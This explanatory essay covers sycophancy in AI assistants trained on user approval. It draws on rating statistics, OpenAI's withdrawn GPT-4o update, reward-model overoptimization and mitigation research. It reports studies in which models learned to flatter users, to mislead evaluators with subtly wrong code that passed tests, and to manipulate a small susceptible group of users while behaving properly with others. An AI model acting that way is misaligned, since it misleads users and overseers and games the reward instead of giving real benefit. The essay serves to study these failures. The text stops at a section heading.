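If raters prefer the response that congratulates the woman on finding love, a developer might hope to correct the error by asking more people. Cabot's staff could not do this because they had only a few hundred boys. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and OpenAI can collect their reactions within seconds. How much the extra feedback helps depends on why the raters are wrong.

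### What a million ratings can fix

Suppose people rate a response on a numerical scale. Each rating is the response's true value $v$, plus a bias $b$ that all the raters share, plus an error that is peculiar to one rater and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ ratings is then

$$v + b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where the last term is the standard error, the typical size of the random error that remains after averaging. It shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. The bias doesn't shrink at all.

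If ratings are biased upward by 0.3 and have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is 0.1 with a hundred ratings and 0.001 with a million, but the average is about 0.3 too high either way. A developer with a hundred ratings would at least report a margin of error of 0.2, while one with a million would report 0.002 around the wrong number. The standard error falls to the size of the bias after about 11 ratings, so most of the benefit of collecting more comes very early.

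Approval training mostly uses comparisons, in which a rater's general generosity cancels out but a liking for agreement doesn't, because it favours one response over the other. Suppose a flattering response is worse than its rival by 0.2 points on a preference model's scale, but raters give it an extra 0.3 for the flattery. It then leads by 0.1, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it 52.5% of the votes. The flattering response would come out ahead about two times in three with 100 votes, and practically every time with 10,000.

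A large number of ratings can also come from an unusual group of people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users can leave on its assistant's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. The hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which users were bonding with the AI, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. Meta could collect a million hearts from a billion messages, but they would still overrepresent people in a warm mood. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users give explicit feedback, and notes that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

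### Whether users' feedback is too noisy to learn from

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn even from feedback that users write in their own words. People often give such feedback in the course of a conversation, for example by asking for labels on a chart that lacks them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations for feedback. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

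Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model write new responses to replace ones that users had complained about, showing it either the complaint or only the original request. They trained two small models on the new responses and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers. On a benchmark of 80 short questions, including the complaint improved the score in three of four comparisons. On a benchmark of longer, more complicated requests, it lowered the score in all four, once from about 52 to 32. One explanation they offer is that these longer requests were already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes followed them less closely.

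They were also wary of praise. In one of their two collections of conversations, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and the users were encouraging the model. A developer who rewarded every praised response would also reward some of the responses to those prompts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the AI judges for the disappointing results. In their test on real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when given the user's complaint and 70% without it. A small model managed 53% with the complaint and 26% without. The researchers then had an AI judge compare the two versions in cases where only the one written with the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge chose the repaired version in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. If Liu and colleagues' graders had the same weakness,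 they could have marked real improvements as failures.

This is a good objection, but an AI also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its judgments matched a human's only weakly (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, for errors the researchers had planted. Complaints helped with those errors too, raising the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%. The evidence that models can use feedback is therefore strong for planted errors but less certain for real ones.

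Wang and colleagues give another reason to take complaints seriously. In a collection of about 89,000 conversations, 12% contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5% contained signs of satisfaction. They trained a model to prefer new responses it had generated over the ones that had disappointed users, and its score on the benchmark of harder requests rose from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method that used a similar amount of data, but used praised responses as the examples to imitate, lowered the score to 37.9. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed solely to the use of complaints rather than praise.

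Complaints seem to give developers a noisy but usable signal, and collecting more of them should help, but people can only complain about mistakes they notice. The man who asked about metformin would not have written back to correct the advice to stop taking it, because he didn't know it was wrong.

### Half a million rated conversations

Raters who share a bias agree with one another, so researchers have to look for the bias in other ways. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude is the largest attempt to find it in everyday use.

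The researchers used AI models to grade 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments in the user's place, or take over personal decisions and messages. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because they could usually see only that a conversation might do harm. On a test set, more than 95% of the AI grades were within one level of human grades on a four-level scale from none to severe.

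Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to displace their moral judgment, and 1 in 6,000 to displace their decisions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. The researchers calculate that a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. In the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, Claude usually agreed with what the user already suspected, for instance that colleagues or a government agency were watching them, and rarely invented anything.

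The researchers also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems thumbs-up more often than average, and the pattern was consistent across topics.

The researchers then looked for signs in the conversations that harm had actually happened. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. Conversations in which users had visibly acted against their own values or judgment got fewer thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more than average.

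The result for false beliefs is the closest to what McCord found. A person who has come to believe something false can't hold it against the assistant while still believing it. The lower ratings for regretted actions are weaker evidence that users eventually correct themselves, because the researchers often identified those cases by the regret itself, and someone who has just typed "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The count also leaves out people who regretted a message but never told Claude.

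Sharma and colleagues interpret the ratings carefully because users chose whether to leave one, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. People who confide in an assistant may be more grateful whatever it tells them. If so, much of the extra approval would cancel out when a rater compares two replies to the same message, so it would do less damage in training.

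One of their experiments tests this more directly. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit a disempowering reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, to choose the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the preference model had learned to strongly favour disempowering replies, choosing from larger sets should have produced more of them, but the rate changed little.

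The preference model did not show the strong bias that users' thumbs ratings seemed to contain, which is encouraging. But it didn't protect users either, since it sometimes chose a less safe reply when a safer one was available. The AI that graded the replies was inconsistent, sometimes giving different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. The experiment covers only one company's preference model, used only to choose among finished replies, so a model trained more heavily on raw thumbs data could behave differently.

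### How OpenAI caught a mistake in days

The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

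OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were worried mainly about its tone. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. It decided to release the update because users approved of it, despite the testers' unease.

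OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, McCord first reported harm from Cabot's program more than thirty years after it closed.

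Speed clearly helped, but the quickest feedback, users' thumbs ratings, had already failed. Those ratings probably contributed to the problem, and the updated model then scored well in an A/B test that also counted them. Testers had felt a vague discomfort with the update, and users complained once everyone had it. Flattery is also unusually easy to notice, because it is visible in a single reply and people could compare the model with the one they had used just before the update.

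When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. They weren't asking for the April update back, so their protest doesn't prove that they wanted to be flattered. Nor does their attachment to the model show that it had been good for them, since the boys in Cabot's program were also fond of their counsellors, and the program didn't help them.

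OpenAI responded to the failure by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promising to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. That should catch another sudden increase in flattery, but a gradual change would be harder to see. In the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year. There was no single update to withdraw, and users had no version from just before the change to compare. The researchers can't say why the increase happened. New models may have behaved differently, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

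Fast feedback would also miss harm that takes years to develop, such as losing the habit of making one's own decisions. It would miss most harm to other people too. If an assistant encourages a woman to send her sister an angry message about their father's birthday, the sister can't rate that advice.

### Asking again after the outcome

After the April episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Someone who rates advice later has an advantage, because they may have seen what it led to.

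Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice immediately during training is partly rating a prediction about how it will turn out, so an assistant can get a better rating by making that prediction more optimistic. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the researchers simulate an outcome and show it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant promised, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

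They tested the idea with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to choose one of three products or buy nothing. Only the assistant can see the specifications. The researchers trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase, with an AI playing the customer for both. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The version trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the other version told the truth.

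The researchers then had 200 people use one version or the other. Each person rated the assistant before and after learning whether the product they had chosen met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
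| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored −1 if the person bought something unsuitable, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought something suitable at a good price. Before people saw the outcome, they rated an assistant that misled them about the same as one that helped. A million more such ratings would only have measured the small difference more precisely, but one piece of information about the outcome was enough to tell the two assistants apart.

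The purchases were imaginary, though, and the models were small and are now old. The outcome was also unusually clear, since a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't.

The evidence from everyday use is much thinner. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and to rate it again when an email on a related subject arrived. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 conversations and fell in 32 of those. In an interview, one participant described confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had explained, then learning from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

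Most of the conversations were about homework, and a related email doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. Of the five measures, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and only barely (p = 0.045). With five independent measures and no real change, the chance that at least one would look significant is about 23%. Repeated surveys can also alter the answers. One participant said the surveys had made her more aware of how readily the assistant affirmed her. The study shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings during ordinary use, but it doesn't establish how much people generally change their minds.

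Delaying the rating also fixes only part of the problem. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess both $Y_1$, the outcome with it, and $Y_0$, the outcome without it. Waiting may reveal $Y_1$, but the rater still has to guess $Y_0$. The men McCord questioned had three decades of hindsight, and most of those who answered still praised the program. Delayed ratings should work well for advice about televisions, where a bad outcome is enough to show that the advice was bad. They should work less well for the woman deciding whether to move, because she will never find out how the other choice would have gone.

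### What scale makes possible when someone measures outcomes

To estimate $Y_0$, researchers need a comparison group, and for this the size of AI services is a real advantage. Suppose a harm affects 1.0% of people who use one version of an assistant and 1.1% of people who use another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.010 \times 0.990 + 0.011 \times 0.989\,\right]}{(0.011 - 0.010)^2} \approx 160{,}000$$

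people. No youth program could enrol that many. With 253 boys in each group, the Cambridge-Somerville study could not reliably have detected even a fourfold rise in such a harm, from 1% to 4%. For ChatGPT in April 2025, two groups of 160,000 would have been about one in 1,600 of its weekly users. The difference is also worth detecting, because an extra 0.1% of 500 million people is half a million.

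The advantage is only useful if the company measures harm directly. Counting thumbs in two huge groups would show very precisely which version people like. Measuring harms such as debt, illness or a failed exam requires following people outside the chat, with their consent, and some will drop out. Suppose 90% of participants answer a follow-up survey, but only 80% of the people harmed in the group with the worse version do. The harm rate among respondents in that group would be about 0.98%, and the increase would disappear. Adding participants would not fix this, because the missing answers also bias the result.

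Meta has already run an experiment large enough to detect small effects. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of its assistant, with at least a million prompts for each. One version had no reward for predicted hearts, and the others gave that reward a moderate or a large weight. The moderate weight raised hearts by 9.7% and the large weight by 28%. At the usual rate of one heart per thousand messages, a 28% increase is about 280 extra hearts per million messages, which a small study would have missed.

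But the experiment counted hearts. In earlier tests, the version that gave hearts the most weight had scored lower for helpfulness, as judged by a model trained on expert raters' preferences. Han and colleagues say that hearts are a practical stand-in and that they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. They chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. That makes hearts a better guide to whether people come back, but people may come back to an assistant that does them no good.

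Some researchers do measure what happens to users. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT on how using ChatGPT affects emotional well-being. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes another MIT group, led by Sinan Aral, that is randomly assigning people to assistants with different levels of sycophancy and will measure the quality of their decisions. The group varies how far the assistant shifts its answers towards the user's beliefs, how much its tone flatters the user, and how people interact with it. Its members suspect that some flattery may help people use good advice if they lack confidence.

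That experiment has no reported results yet. Raphaël Raux, one of the researchers, says that AI companies reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help users. So a company could already have run a large trial of this kind without outsiders knowing the results.

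## What changes when approval is the training target and not only a survey

The men McCord questioned were praising a program that had already ended. If Cabot had asked the boys every week which counsellor they liked best and told the rest of the staff to copy him, the habits the boys enjoyed would have spread whether or not those habits did any good. Approval training works more like this hypothetical program, so in this respect the risk is greater than the precedent suggests.

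### What choosing by approval does to benefit

The simplest way to use a preference model is best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes several responses to a prompt and only the highest-scoring one is kept. This leaves the assistant unchanged, but it pushes responses in the same direction as reinforcement learning and is much easier to analyse.

Let $A$ be the approval and $B$ the benefit of each possible response to a prompt, both on scales where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

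$$B = rA + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ is the part of benefit that approval misses. $E$ also follows a bell curve and is unrelated to $A$, so it still averages zero among the responses with the highest approval. The expected benefit of the chosen response is therefore $r$ times its expected approval. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve averages about 1.77, so choosing the most approved of 16 responses gains $1.77r$ standard deviations of benefit.

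| Correlation between approval and benefit | Best of 2 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.28 | +0.88 | +1.62 |
| 0.1 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.32 |
| −0.2 | −0.11 | −0.35 | −0.65 |

Approval for the best of 16 rises by 1.77 standard deviations in every row. A developer who watched only approval could not tell whether users were gaining or losing.

Approval that correlates only weakly with benefit can still be worth training on, as long as the correlation is positive, because its errors average out over many choices. This is a good argument for the sceptical view. At a correlation of 0.1, about 43% of the chosen responses are less beneficial than an average one, but the rest more than make up for them. At the correlations of 0.06 and 0.18 implied by Balepur and colleagues' study of problem-solving plans, choosing the most approved of 16 plans would increase benefit by 0.11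 and 0.32 standard deviations.

The average gain can be positive even when responses get worse on many prompts, though. If the correlation is 0.5 on half of all prompts and −0.3 on the other half, the average gain from the best of 16 is still 0.18, but the assistant improves by 0.88 on the first half and gets worse by 0.53 on the second. The formula also measures gains relative to an average response by the same model, so it can't show whether people would have been better off with no response.

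### Why stronger selection can undo the gain

If approval and benefit are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing from more responses always helps. Real ratings may not fit this model, because errors in approval can have heavy tails, meaning extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

Suppose that approval equals benefit exactly for 999 responses in 1,000. The remaining one contains some trick, perhaps lavish praise, that puts its approval score 6 standard deviations above average whatever its benefit. The correlation between approval and benefit is then about 0.98. Choosing the response with the highest approval out of 16 raises benefit by an average of 1.74 standard deviations, and choosing from 100 raises it by 2.27. Among 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and the average gain falls to 1.19. Among 10,000, a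 response with the trick is nearly always chosen, and the average gain is practically zero.

Heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the gain, but they don't cause a loss by themselves. A loss occurs only if the correlation reverses among the highest-scoring responses. Length could cause such a reversal. If raters prefer a full paragraph to a single line, the preference model may learn that longer is better, and training against it may then produce ten pages when one would be enough.

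*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect at OpenAI, on models that are now very old. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large preference model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller preference models on most of those labels. They then used the smaller models to select responses or to train an assistant. As the optimisation got stronger, the large model's scores rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

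They also proved that the true score could never have fallen if the smaller models' errors had been normally distributed and independent of the true score. Each extra point on the smaller model's scale would then have raised the true score by a fixed fraction of a point. Since the true score did fall, the errors must have been more harmful than those in the table above.

Simple formulas described the curves well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, so that it measures how far the responses have moved from those of the starting model. The gain in true score was approximately

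$$d\,(a - b\,d) \quad \text{for best-of-n}, \qquad d\,(a - b \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ governs the early gain and $b$ how quickly errors take over. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully on selections from up to 60,000. Larger preference models and more comparisons generally gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the preference models learned almost nothing.

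Developers can't avoid over-optimisation by skipping the preference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on paired choices. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. Discouraging long answers did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

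In the newest work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how much extra data helps. They repeated the 2022 design with a far larger model standing in for people, trained preference models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of that formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. A formula using the plain logarithm fitted nearly as well and also implies quickly diminishing returns.

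Their mathematical model is close to the one above because it treats training as using imperfect comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve. It also implies that the distance a developer can usefully train a model grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern held when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the choices, so careless raters are not the main danger.

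All three experiments used an AI model as the final judge. They measured how far a preference model departs from its raters, but not how far the raters' approval departs from benefit. Gao and colleagues point out that this second mismatch also causes over-optimisation, for instance when people choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted.

### Training that adapts to the people judging

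A preference model could copy its raters' judgments perfectly and still reward responses that mislead them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this with models that are now out of date, comparing human evaluators' verdicts with the correct answers before and after the models were trained on approval. The evaluators accepted more wrong answers once the models had been trained this way.

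On the programming task, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators devised, although nobody had designed the training to deceive the evaluators. The models' code was also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. So training can weaken the correlation between approval and benefit that a developer measured beforehand.

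Users also differ in how easily they can be misled. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative or deceptive responses. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

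That result suggests that an average can hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose the correlation between approval and benefit is 0.5 for 98% of users and −0.2 for the other 2%. Choosing the most approved of 16 responses would still raise average benefit by 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 0.88 if the correlation were 0.5 for everyone. Most developers don't measure average benefit directly, and one who did would hardly notice the difference. A random sample of 30 users would also have a 55% chance of including nobody from the 2%. The experiment used simulated users and the researchers were looking for the behaviour, so it shows that the behaviour can happen but not how often it happens in commercial products.

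### When training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied case in which raters may reward something other than benefit. Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect if training is strong. The training goal described earlier, which rewards high scores and penalises distance from the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

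Here $\pi_0(y)$ is how likely the starting model is to give response $y$, $\pi(y)$ is how likely the trained model is to give it, and $s(y)$ is the preference model's score. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger training.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one in 55% of comparisons, which gives agreement a reward 0.2 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses differ in no other way, the trained model agrees 41% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$, 65% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 93% at $\beta = 0.05$. A near-even split among raters can therefore produce an assistant that almost always agrees. Training also amplifies a preference for correction. If raters prefer the correcting response by the same margin, agreement falls from 20% to about 3% at $\beta = 0.1$.

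*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Training makes a behaviour more common when the starting model's responses that show it tend to score higher than its other responses. The effect is largest when the starting model sometimes agrees with a falsehood and sometimes doesn't, because training has nothing to amplify in a model that never agrees. Whether training increases or reduces agreement can depend on how hard the developer trains, since a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones.

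They then took a set of prompts in which the user was wrong and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public preference models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing from more responses made the assistant more sycophantic, and on the others it made the assistant less so. Preference training can therefore reduce agreement with false beliefs overall while increasing it on a large minority of questions.

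In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this bias in human choices. They analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that crowd workers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label the pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. People also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

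The same researchers wrote 266 prompts, each stating a user's misconception. The preference model behind Claude 2 (2023) scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging replies to somebody else's message, though some of them may have shared the misconception.

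Optimising against that preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the preference model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from a different starting model, the chosen responses were less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or change answers to match the user's opinion.

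Agreement is often the right response, so counting all of it as flattery exaggerates the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, separated claims that deserved agreement from those that did not. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

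| Collection of choices | Who chose | All claims | False claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People have only a weak overall preference for agreement, and much of it appears where the user is right. This is evidence against the idea that people reward flattery everywhere. But the Arena figure for false claims about morals and relationships is large, and the task-dependent view predicts trouble with this kind of question.

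Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the bias would be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. Arena visitors rate answers to their own prompts. The three collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the conjecture is right, ordinary users' thumbs-up ratings are a riskier training signal than paid raters' choices.

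### How much of the blame belongs to approval

Models learn some sycophancy before anyone rates them, so approval training can't have caused all of it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, saved at different stages of training. Even the starting models, which had only learned to predict text, moved towards an answer that the user suggested in the question, and they gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from a stranger known to be unreliable.

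The results were different when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The starting models mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version abandoned them more often, and most released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. If the user named a wrong alternative, the trained models switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases. Several gave up firmly held answers almost as often as guesses.

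Most of this change came before preference training, by the time the models had learned to imitate example conversations. Preference training then made it worse in the OLMo 2 family of models and milder in the Tülu 3 family. So a developer who finds that a finished assistant gives in too easily can't assume that approval caused it.

The preference stage can also pass on sycophancy without any flattering examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, OLMo 3, became sycophantic at that stage even though its training pairs were neutral. It picked up the sycophancy from another model that had supplied training responses. Six other methods of training on pairs produced at least as much sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect,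 although the same technique worked well against other unwanted behaviours.

This weakens the link between current raters and future assistants. A new model could flatter users because people approved of flattery in an older model whose responses ended up in the new model's training data. The habit would also be hard to fix by hiring better raters, since it doesn't depend on anyone preferring flattery in the new data.

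### How sycophantic leading models are

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) tested 11 models between March and September 2025. On ordinary requests for advice, the models validated the user's feelings or views in 72% of responses, compared with 22% for people who answered the same questions.

Validation may be kind, so the researchers added a stricter test. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and had an AI rewrite each post from the other person's point of view. On average, the models told both people they were not at fault in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o.

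Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. The 14 models wrongly agreed in 0.2% to 48% of cases, with some Claude models near the bottom of the range. They did so most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear a different view, averaging 34% with those users and 14% with the most open ones.

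A short description of the user, placed just before the message, made all 14 models wrongly agree more often. The increase averaged seven percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A description of somebody else had little effect. Assistants increasingly keep information about their users, so a test that presents each question without history probably underestimates sycophancy in everyday use. The users were artificial, though, and the researchers wrote the messages to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversations.

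The newest models, such as GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, were released too late to be included in either study. But Gray Swan's tracker covers recent models, and its sycophancy score for Gemini 4 Hydrogen suggests that sycophancy is still a problem.

### What developers can do about it

Developers have several defences, and the simplest is to stop training early. The KL penalty keeps an assistant close to its starting model, which should help it avoid the stage where errors take over. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping sooner. It did not improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Developers who want to stop when the true score peaks also need to know when that happens. Gao and colleagues could tell because they had defined the true score themselves, but nobody has such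 a score for how much advice about a marriage helps.

Developers can also collect fresh ratings as the model changes and retrain the preference model on them. If a developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d \log k$. Retraining corrects the preference model where it has diverged from its raters' judgments, but it doesn't correct the raters' own mistakes.

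Combining approval with other signals can do more. Suppose approval has a correlation of −0.2 with benefit on some kind of request, and a second signal that is unrelated to approval has a correlation of 0.3. Adding the two with equal weight gives a score whose correlation with benefit is

$$\frac{-0.2 + 0.3}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.07,$$

so choosing the best of 16 would gain 0.12 standard deviations instead of losing 0.35. If the second signal has less than two-thirds of the weight of approval, however, the loss returns. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update, in which new rewards weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy back, describes a shift of this kind.

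A more targeted method is to subtract points for agreeing with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the example where raters preferred agreement by 55 to 45, the penalty would be the same 0.2 points that agreement had gained from the raters' bias. They did not train a model this way, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection. The method must reliably detect both agreement and when the user is wrong. This is feasible for arithmetic, but much harder when a user gives her side of a quarrel with her sister.

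Written principles can replace some human judgments, and even a brief instruction can help. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave Claude 2's preference model a user's request for truthful answers before it scored responses, it selected less sycophantic ones. The preference model in Anthropic's more recent test also did not strongly favor disempowering replies.

But principles can reintroduce the bias without naming it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts. The researchers trained a small model on guides for 20 such values, and on opposite guides that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the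 models wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time when the guide promoted the value and 36.9% when it played the value down.

The three-point gap is modest, but it grew steadily during training. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. When they chose 20 values at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. Ye and colleagues cite a related experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. A developer who writes "be supportive" into a model's principles should therefore test how the model applies it.

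Testing seems to reduce the forms of sycophancy that developers look for. OpenAI had tried to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, and on the *ELEPHANT* tests GPT-5 took both sides of a quarrel about half as often as GPT-4o and gave clearer advice. But it accepted unfounded assumptions in users' messages more often than any other model tested, including GPT-4o. Developers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell which changes produced these results.

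Preference training can help fix the problem if the preferred responses are chosen by a standard other than user approval. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the preferred response validated the user only when people answering the same question had done so. On requests for advice, the original model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did, while the retrained model validated them 12 points less often than people did, which may be too cold for someone in distress. A similar attempt to stop the model from accepting users' assumptions barely worked. If a woman asks how to make her sister apologise, the retrained model may offer her less sympathy and still not ask whether her sister did anything wrong.

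## What trials found when they measured both users' opinion of an AI and its effect on them

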